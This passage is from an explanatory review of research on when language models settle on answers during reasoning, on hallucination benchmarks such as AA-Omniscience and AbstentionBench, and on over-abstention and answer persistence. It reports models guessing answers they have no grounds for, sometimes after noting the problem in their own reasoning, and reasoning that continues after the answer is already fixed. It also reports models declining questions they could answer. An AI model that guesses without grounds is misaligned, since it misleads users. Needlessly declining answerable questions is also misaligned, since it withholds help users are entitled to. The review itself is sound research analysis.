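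Only about 13% of the decision points in the dataset called for an intervention, so Mendi and Bent used AUROC instead of accuracy as their main measure. The examples that called for an intervention came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the others came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe trained on the mixture could have learned to recognise the source. Mendi and Bent avoided this by testing within groups of similar scenarios, where the early signal was much weaker.

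They also trained a classifier on only the words of the conversation, and chose the best layer for each probe without using the test examples. The table shows results for the original model with reasoning and for a version they fine-tuned to output the decision directly.

| Model and position | Probe AUROC | AUROC from the words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
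| Original model, after reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Directly trained model, at the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the original model started to reason, the probe could predict its choice from its activations hardly better than from the words of the conversation. The probe's score was about the same three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and rose only at the end. That late rise is weaker evidence than the early failure, because by then the probe could be detecting a decision that the model had just written or was about to write. The high score for the directly trained model is unsurprising, since its next token is the decision, but it shows that a probe at the prompt can detect this kind of choice when the model has made it.

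Before the reasoning, the activations did contain information about which of five kinds of help the conversation needed. A probe identified the right kind about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, probe accuracy had fallen to 34%. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first identifies the situation and then works out whether to act on it.

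Reasoning also changed what the model did. With reasoning, the original model intervened at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 99% without it, but it also missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 3%. Some of this change came from the presence of reasoning rather than its content. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 28% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%. The difference of about 13 points suggests that the first half of the reasoning had a modest influence of its own.

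These results come from one model, and the timing analysis used only 196 examples, mostly three-line reconstructions of conversations. In complete conversations, the activations before reasoning did predict the decision somewhat better than the words alone, though much less well than the activations after reasoning. Mendi and Bent therefore don't claim that the choice is always absent at the start.

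### Why a leaning fits best

A probe might get a high AUROC from features of the question alone, so the score is unconvincing without a comparison with predictions made from the text alone. This is especially true for tools, whose purpose is often obvious from the request. But features of the question don't explain why steering along the probe's direction changes tool calls when steering along an unrelated direction doesn't.

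The idea that a model settles on its answer before it starts to reason fits the anachronism questions best. The probe predicted those answers nearly perfectly even though Cox and colleagues sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.7, so ordinary variation in the reasoning can rarely have changed the answer. But misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers on this task in every model. Another model had edited that reasoning, so the original model would not normally have written it.

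We would also expect a high AUROC if the model only leaned towards a choice before reasoning. Suppose a model leans towards a tool call on 100 requests and against one on another 100, and reasoning reverses five leanings in each group. A probe that reads the leanings perfectly will predict the final choices with an AUROC of 0.95. The score depends on how often reasoning changes the choice, and doesn't show whether reasoning could have changed the others.

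Running the same prompt many times is a simpler test, much like Shkolnikov's check for hidden commitments in guessing games. If 70 runs out of 100 end in a tool call and 30 don't, the choice was still open when the reasoning began. The smaller forecasting model was run ten times on each of 296 questions, which is close to this test. Even at a temperature of 0.2, only 66% of runs on average gave the most common answer to a question, so the prompt had fixed the probability of each forecast but not which one the model would give.

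The leaning seems to be stronger when the model can work out more of the answer immediately. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in two much larger reasoning models, whose answers could be read early for questions that mainly required recall but not for difficult science questions.

A choice made early isn't necessarily separate from what the model writes. A planned rhyme and a forecast given without reasoning are both content, and both can exist well before the model writes them, just as a tool call can. The steering experiments so far have not distinguished a change in the choice to act from a change in the model's assessment of the request.

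## When an answer becomes settled during reasoning

A model that starts reasoning with only a leaning towards an answer has to make a final choice at some point before it replies. The timing helps show whether the choice is separate from the text, because if the answer was final hundreds of tokens before the model wrote it, the model didn't choose it by writing it. Researchers' estimates of how much reasoning comes after this point vary widely, partly because they define "final" differently.

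### The odds between two answers

The most exact definition comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, and applies to questions with two possible answers. After every token, they compute how likely the model would be to continue with each of two complete endings, such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". The log-odds between them is:

δ = ln P("yes" ending) − ln P("no" ending)

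At a δ of 0 the two endings are equally likely. At a δ of 2 the "yes" ending is about 7.4 times as likely, which is 88% if these are the only two possibilities. The calculation uses the model's own output probabilities, so it needs no trained probe. Three definitions follow from it:

- Answer onset is the first token at which software can read the answer from the text.
- Commitment time is the first earlier token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that δ doesn't change sign between then and onset.
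- Lead is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

Here is an invented sequence in which the model answers "yes" at token 10:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5 | −2.6 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

At token 2, δ is large but favours "no". At token 4 it favours "yes", but by less than the threshold of 2. At token 5 it passes the threshold and stays positive, so the commitment time is 5 and the lead is 10 − 5 = 5 tokens. The dip to 1.4 at token 6 doesn't change this, because after commitment δ only has to stay positive. With a threshold of 5 instead of 2, commitment would move to token 8 and the lead would shrink to 2 tokens.

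An observer at token 2 would have put the chance of "no" at 93%. An observer at token 5 couldn't rule out another reversal either, so the commitment time can be identified only in retrospect.

### Why rerunning a greedy model proves nothing

With greedy decoding, stopping a model midway through its reasoning and letting it continue can't show whether its answer was already settled. The model will always reach the same answer, because the same text always leads to the same next token.

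Suppose a model using greedy decoding is asked whether 17 times 4 is even, and it writes "17 × 4 = 68, so yes". Restarting it after "17", or even before the first word, produces "yes" again. By this test, every greedy answer would count as settled from the start, including those that depend on a calculation the model has yet to do. Zhang and colleagues call the result a tautology. An informative test has to do something other than replay the text, such as compare probabilities, force an early answer or sample a different continuation.

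### Leads in Qwen3-4B

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple arithmetic questions and a five-line template to fill in. In the main task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It wrote two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and finally the verdict, "yes" or "no". Other versions changed the wording of the prompt, replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative", or asked which of two sums was larger. A later replication used stricter templates.

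| Task | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, other answer words | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The median lead on the even-or-odd tasks was only 9 or 10 tokens, so some very long leads raised the averages. The template also inflates the leads, because the verdict is clear once the model has written "even", but the software doesn't register it until the last line. A lead of three or four tokens may be little more than the gap between "even" and the final verdict. The comparison task is better evidence of early commitment, since a lead of 31 tokens out of 37 means that δ had settled before the model wrote most of its working.

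The model sometimes commits early to a wrong answer. It got 10 of the 64 comparison questions wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to its answer before onset, by 18.6 tokens on average. So δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect commitment as it happened, by stopping at the first token where δ was at least 2 in either direction and its recent signs agreed. On the even-or-odd tasks, this rule stopped almost immediately and predicted the eventual answer 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance, even though a δ of 2 nominally means 88% confidence. Early values of δ probably predicted poorly because δ measures how the model would finish if the verdict came next, and at the start of the template the verdict is four lines away. Rules tuned on separate examples from the stricter templates predicted 90% to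 100% of answers.

Steering had little effect. At the highest strength, it moved δ by an average of 0.12 in the intended direction, but δ was typically about 2.6 from zero. It reversed the favoured ending in under 2% of cases and changed none of the final answers. The intervention was too weak to show whether the state that δ measures normally causes the answer.

### Demanding an answer early

Most reasoning problems have more than two possible answers, and the reasoning runs to hundreds of tokens. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends reasoning, and made the model answer. The answer counts as settled once it stops changing. If the model answers C, B, C, D, D, D, the answer settles at the first D.

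The headline result for Qwen3-4B is that the answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 36% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 19% | 43% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 65% |
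| Choosing one tool from a list | 98% | 41% |

The last column seems to cover only questions where the answer changed at least once, because if an answer never changed, all the reasoning would count. Most of the mathematics answers did change, including at least 90% of GPT-OSS-20B's. The title therefore fits tool selection much better than mathematics. But the model always had to choose a tool, so the 98% applies only to which tool to use, not whether to call one.

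On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B switched to another answer and back within three sentences about twice per question. Datta and colleagues smoothed out these reversals by accepting a new answer only after it had lasted several sentences, which reduced the average number of changes from 3.6 to 0.6. Smoothing makes an answer look settled earlier, and it assumes that a short reversal isn't a real change of choice.

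### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) also forced answers after every sentence, but measured the probability of the model's answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this probability the most. If the probability goes from 0.30 to 0.35, 0.33, 0.92 and then 0.94, the boundary is the sentence that raised it from 0.33 to 0.92.

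In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This difference in size is better evidence of a sudden commitment than the existence of a largest rise, which is no evidence by itself because every sequence has one. The largest rise came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the benchmark. In Gemma 4 26B, it came only 13% to 23% of the way through, so more than three-quarters of the reasoning took place after the answer had settled.

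Scalena and colleagues describe the later reasoning as "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this in GPT-OSS-20B, they altered numbers in its reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer 61% of the time if the changes came before the boundary and 95% of the time if they came after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

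The reasoning before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the early numbers were altered, the later text was missing, so the model could not use it to correct the errors. Altering half of the numbers in the later reasoning changed 28% of the answers, so that part matters too. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the model can reach its answer without the later reasoning. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may have other uses, and that demanding an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have continued reasoning.

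### Reading the answer with a probe

Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations up to any point in the reasoning. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token. An answer counts as settled when the probe's confidence passes a chosen level.

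In DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from beginning to end on 215 of 522 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. Stopping the reasoning once confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

The probe's prediction can still change after reaching high confidence. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, its reasoning first turned to the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Then the difference between the versions came up in the reasoning, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

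The measures give very different figures for how much reasoning follows the settled answer:

| An answer is settled when | Share of the text that follows |
|---|---|
| The log-odds pass 2 and keep their sign | 37% to 85%, or 8% to 32% with stricter templates |
| The forced answer changes for the last time | 36% to 65% in Qwen3-4B |
| The probability of the forced answer rises the most | 77% to 87% in Gemma 4 26B, 32% to 57% in GPT-OSS-20B |
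| A probe passes a set confidence | 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond in DeepSeek-R1 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that a question's difficulty largely determines how early an answer settles, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. The two studies may disagree because of the questions they chose. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, which would remove most of the easy recall questions, where Boppana and colleagues found that answers settled earliest.

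### A probe may be reading the next word

A model often names several candidate answers while reasoning, before it reaches a conclusion. Just before it writes one of them, such as "Lyon", its activations must contain whatever will produce that word. A probe that detects "Lyon" at that point may be detecting the next word rather than the final answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They used only puzzles that the model solved, and took its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the candidate about to appear and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

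| Model | Next candidate | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

The guessing rate is higher for the next candidate than for the final answer because the right answer is never next, which leaves one fewer option. For Qwen3.5-4B, the advantage over guessing was 0.732 for the next candidate and 0.035 for the final answer. In the conclusion, a probe predicted the final answer with an accuracy of 0.18 sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, 0.39 four tokens before and 0.86 one token before. A probe can therefore score highly because the answer is the next thing the model will write.

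The low score for the final answer might also mean the probe was too weak. Han and colleagues tested this by modifying the activations to include an artificial signal for the right answer. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised Qwen's score from 0.221 to 0.317, so the probe could detect at least that kind of signal. The model may still encode its answer in a form the probe can't detect.

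On MMLU, the result was the opposite. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 467 questions with reasoning switched on, and used attention probes over all the text so far to predict the next option the model would mention and its final answer. At positions where the two differed, the probes beat always guessing the most common letter by 0.23 for the next option and 0.63 for the final answer.

The advantage for the final answer was already 0.40 before the reasoning referred to any option by letter, so it did not just reflect something the model had already written. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so the probe wasn't just solving the questions itself.

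The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and the positions tested. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks with the MMLU method, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory analysis, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU, so a difference between models probably doesn't explain everything. The type of probe may be part of the explanation, because the DecisionDepth probe read a single token, and Boppana and colleagues had found that single-token probes could barely predict final answers even where attention probes succeeded.

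Han and colleagues ran a causal test of whether the activations before a candidate's name affect the final answer, but it failed. As a check on the method, they steered Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate at the point where it wrote its answer, which should have been the easiest place to change it. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the steering. They then replaced the whole activation vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another's. The model named the substituted candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the vector came from a random position, yet only 0.5% of final answers changed. This suggests that the next word and the final answer can vary separately. But the vector just before a word has to encode that word, so the 70% is mostly expected, and they treat the whole test as exploratory.

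The objection applies to probes, but much less to forced answers or log-odds, which measure what the model would write as its answer. It also doesn't explain why Boppana and colleagues could often read the answer at the very start of the reasoning, before the model was about to name any option.

### Single tokens that change the outcome

A forced answer shows what a model would answer at the point where it is interrupted, but not where its reasoning would end up if it continued. Random sampling could take the reasoning in several directions, so researchers generate many continuations from the same point and count the final answers.

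Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They took a greedy response, found the alternatives with a probability of at least 5% at every token, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A forking token is one where sampling a different token leads to very different final answers.

In one question, the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations sampled from early in the response most often ended with Robin Tunney, the correct answer. After the model wrote "Mia", nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the final answer would have been different. A greedy rerun would have produced Mia Sara every time, even from a point where Robin Tunney was the most likely sampled answer, so greedy reruns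 can be misleading.

Some forks were at tokens that don't look like choices. In a problem about electricity costs, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". Bigelow and colleagues tested about 30 questions per task and found at least one abrupt change in 43% of responses to MMLU questions, 27% of responses to school mathematics problems and none of the responses to a simple coin-flipping task.

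Small samples can make the answer look less stable than it is. Suppose the true probability of answer A is 50% at two neighbouring tokens. With 30 continuations from each, the estimates will differ by about 10 percentage points on average from sampling alone. With 200, the average difference falls to about 4 points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 MMLU questions. Most of the variation from token to token was sampling noise. The probability of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, but a few sharp forks remained.

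A model can be uncertain about the next token without being at a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", which makes no difference to the answer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that 83% of the branching points its method chose came during or right after a key step in a mathematical solution. The answer could plausibly change at these points, but their location isn't evidence that it did.

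Forced answers and resampling can disagree about whether an answer is settled. A model that can't multiply 17 by 24 in one pass will give a wrong answer if forced to reply at once, yet 99 of 100 full runs might end in 408, so the outcome is nearly certain before the model has computed it. A model could also answer B whenever it is stopped, even though in 30 of 100 continuations it finds an error and ends with C. The forced answer would then look settled while the outcome was still open.

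Resampling therefore better tests whether later reasoning could change an answer, while forcing an answer better tests whether the model already has one. Neither test locates a separate decision module. In the actress example, the token that settled the answer was also part of its content, and a different draw between "Mia" and "Robin" could have changed both the decision and the content.

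## Answering when the model lacks grounds to answer

Knowing when a model settles on an answer doesn't show whether it should have answered. The first form of overcommitment is unwarranted answering, in which a model gives a substantive answer even though its evidence makes no answer likely enough to be correct. That evidence includes what the model learned in training and what the prompt contains. The likelihood required depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized, as in the earlier scoring rule.

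An unwarranted answer can be correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The correct answer is Faulkner County. A model that knows only that the farm was in Arkansas could guess one of the state's 75 counties at random and happen to be right. A wrong answer can also be warranted. If the prompt includes a court record with a misprint that puts the farm in Polk County, a model has good grounds for answering "Polk County".

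Unwarranted answering also differs from miscalibration. A model that is right 95% of the time when it states 60% confidence is miscalibrated, but it is usually justified in answering. If a model names a random county and states about 1% confidence, it should have abstained, even though it is well calibrated. Unwarranted answering also differs from sounding confident, since "It's definitely Paris" can be well founded and "I believe it was Polk County" can be a pure guess.

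### How often current models guess

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, created AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without documents or web search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that admits not knowing but suggests two possible answers counts as not attempted. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

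The measure of guessing is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not get fully right. A separate net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The table compares four other models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and those for the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the rate for Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures.

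| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon has a low rate but modest accuracy. Out of 100 questions, it gets 48 right and gives wrong answers to 2 of the other 52. Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and gives wrong answers to 12 of the other 21. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate and an accuracy of 0%. On an older version of the test, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

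Only Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have answered between about 12% and 21% of all the questions wrongly. Its 59% rate is not the share of its answers that were wrong.

The rate can also rise without more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If the next version learns the answers to 10 of the questions the first version declined, its rate becomes 20 out of 30, or 67%. This might explain part of the increase from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

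The hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of unwarranted answering, because it leaves out lucky guesses and includes errors the model had good grounds for. But it shows that models with a lot of knowledge can behave very differently. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the original test mainly through its accuracy, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. Its results imply a hallucination rate above 80%. Less than a year later, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. The questions had changed, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

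The amount of reasoning may matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning

AA-Omniscience asks only questions that have an answer. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), covers six kinds of question that a model should not answer directly:

- Nobody knows the answer, as with the outcome of a future election.
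- The question has a false premise, such as why Einstein won a Nobel Prize for relativity (it was for other work).
- The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail. For example, a user gives a dog's dose per kilogram but not its weight.
- The user's intention is unclear, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

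Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it also gave a partial answer. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, which are now several generations old. The models abstained on nearly all questions in one set with unknown answers, but on almost none in a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average to how often they abstained.

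On questions that called for abstention, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The comparison was designed to isolate the effect of reasoning training. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, which reasoning training is meant to improve. When one of the reasoning models, s1.1, could reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed about the same on one mathematics benchmark and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed.

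Tülu 3's developers released a version from each stage of training, and comparing these versions gives a clue to the cause. Abstention mostly improved in the first two stages, when the model learned from example replies and human preferences, then declined after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a computer could check.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty. But they also found that models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning before giving a definite answer, which suggests the models sometimes recognised the problem but didn't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this interpretation. It reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain also helped both reasoning and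 ordinary models, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute unwarranted answers to how developers train and score models. An earlier version of their argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), traces the first errors to learning to predict text. A model can learn that the answer to the farm question is an Arkansas county without learning which one. If it can't tell the true answer from false ones, it will give the false ones some probability too and will sometimes produce one.

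Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. But most benchmarks score accuracy alone, so abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one abstains on the other 40 questions and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second averages 64, with 36 wrong answers. A developer who selects for accuracy will prefer the model that guesses. Deducting 1 point for each wrong answer would lower that model's average to 28 and leave the model that abstains at 60. Even a deduction of 0.2 points would lower the guessing model's average to 56.8.

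Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" evaluations, in which the model is told the penalty for an error. They want to use these rubrics in existing benchmarks because separate tests of hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions are unanswerable, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

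Some tests already reward abstention. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing and gives 1 point for each correct fact. Abstaining also earns 1 point, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it would get more than one fact right on average.

The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, creates a similar incentive. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, has a weight of 5%. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and abstains on the rest, one more correct answer would add 0.1 points to its index score. One wrong answer would raise its hallucination rate from 0 to 2.5% (1 of the 40 questions it didn't get right) and lower its index score by 0.125 points. Guessing would raise its expected score only if the guess had at least a 56% chance of being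 correct.

### What the incentives leave unexplained

Tülu 3 abstained less after training on checkable answers, which fits the incentive account. Scoring can also reward caution. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement on the Intelligence Index to less hallucination, but this doesn't show that Google reduced hallucination to improve its ranking.

Incentives that all developers share can't explain why Argon's rate is 4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 59%. Developers may respond to the same leaderboards differently, or give abstention different weights in their own training. The Intelligence Index also creates only a weak incentive, because strong results elsewhere can easily outweigh it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest-ranked models on the index in November 2026, despite rates of about 57% and 59%.

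The account also applies less directly to unanswerable questions. When a question has no correct answer, a guess can't score a point for accuracy, so accuracy scoring gives a model no reason to guess rather than abstain. To explain guesses on these questions, the account needs the further assumption that a habit of guessing learned on answerable questions carries over. This is plausible, since a model trained on few unanswerable questions gets little practice at declining them, but the scoring incentive doesn't prove it.

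A better scoring rule might not be enough either, since the models in the RiskEval experiment kept answering even under heavy penalties. Training incentives may explain how a model acquired the habit of answering, but they do not explain which part of the network produces it or why instructions often fail to change it.

### Training on a single question

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested how little training it takes to change this behavior in three Qwen3 reasoning models. Their main experiment used a single question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question doesn't give the initial rate. The models often write in their reasoning that this rate is missing, then supply one and state a cost anyway.

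The training uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise to abstain. The other, the student, receives only the question and writes 32 responses. At each token of those responses, the software compares the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token:

divergence = Σ student probability × ln(student probability / teacher probability)

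Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.8 to a token that begins an assumption and 0.2 to one that begins an abstention, while the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this divergence, so the student learns to behave as if it had received the instruction, without anyone having to label the question as unanswerable.

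After ten such updates, Li and Gu tested the student without the instruction on 744 new questions, 404 of them unanswerable:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions, original model | 53.5% | 47.0% | 47.8% |
| With the instruction in the prompt | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| After training | 64.1% | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Correct on answerable questions, original model | 84.7% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
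| After training | 83.8% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Abstained on answerable questions, original model | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After training | 0.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

In the two larger models, training on one question worked better than putting the instruction in the prompt. It also worked slightly better than a single pass through more than 1,000 mixed questions. The smallest model did best after four updates and then got worse.

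In Li and Gu's experiments, training raised Qwen3-4B's rate of abstention on unanswerable questions only when the training prompt lacked necessary information. When they made the training question answerable by restoring the sentence that gave the initial rate, abstention stayed near its original level, at 45.8%. Training on five short non-mathematical prompts with missing information raised it to 76.7% on average.

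### A threshold that training can move

Li and Gu also examined what Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning. Before training, the reasoning identified a problem in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but the model still answered 42.7% of those. That is about 34 of every 100 unanswerable questions, compared with about 20 in which the reasoning did not explicitly identify a problem. Training reduced the 42.7% to 4.5%.

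Training barely changed the model's internal information about answerability. Probes fitted to the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.957, and the same probes scored 0.955 on the trained model. Ten updates on one question could hardly have taught the model much about history or science, yet it abstained more often on unanswerable questions in both subjects.

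These results suggest that how readily a model answers can change separately from its knowledge, as if training had moved a threshold for answering. This could also explain the losses on answerable questions, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points while its unnecessary abstentions rose by 3.2 points. Most of the lost accuracy could therefore have come from more frequent abstention rather than new mistakes. The commit-abstain circuit is also consistent with this, since its components hold information about answerability that the models don't fully use when choosing whether to answer.

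But the training may have strengthened the influence of the missing-information signal instead of moving a threshold, and the two changes would produce similar results here. The stable probe scores are only modest evidence, because a small change in the weights would probably leave most of the information in the network intact anyway.

Also, most of the test questions left out information needed to answer them, which a model can detect by reading carefully. When a model has never learned a fact, such as which county contained the farm, the question itself is complete, so careful reading doesn't reveal the problem. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method can't help when even the teacher fails to detect its uncertainty. They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would reduce the guessing that AA-Omniscience measures in the leading models.

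### Declining questions a model could answer

The opposite error is over-abstention, in which a model declines a question it could have answered correctly. Li and Gu's training caused some over-abstention, and the amount depended on the question they chose. With two of the alternative questions, Qwen3-4B abstained on 6.5% and 6.8% of answerable questions, up from none before training. Longer training made it decline more hard science questions, apparently because the model's own lack of knowledge can closely resemble missing information in the question.

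Estimates of over-abstention vary widely. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models were generally right when they abstained. But the ten small models in the commit-abstain experiments declined 29% of answerable questions. Those models had to choose immediately, whereas Li and Gu's models could work through a problem before replying.

A low hallucination rate can hide over-abstention, because declining an easy question never raises it. The net score has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question in the original AA-Omniscience test would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. They suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, ahead of one that never answered.

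Over-abstention is hard to identify from scores alone, as in the case of the two Gemini models. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets about 10 more right than Argon and 2 or 3 more wrong. If Argon could answer as many questions correctly as Carbon, it gives up about 10 correct answers to avoid 2 or 3 errors. If it could answer fewer, abstaining so often may be appropriate. A direct test would make Argon answer the questions it declined, as the four-phase confidence experiment did with GPT-4o.

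## Holding to an answer already given

In a second form of overcommitment, a model can become more confident in an answer because it has already given it. For example, it might give "Lyon" a 60% probability before answering and 80% a turn later, with no new evidence. Psychologists call the same tendency in people choice-supportive bias. Yet chatbots also have a reputation for dropping correct answers as soon as someone disagrees, so any explanation has to account for both behaviors.

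### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured both with two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, was right about 76% of the time. Each trial had four steps:

1. The model answers, and the researchers record the calibrated probability of its choice.
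2. A second prompt repeats the question and either shows the model's answer or has "xx" in its place.
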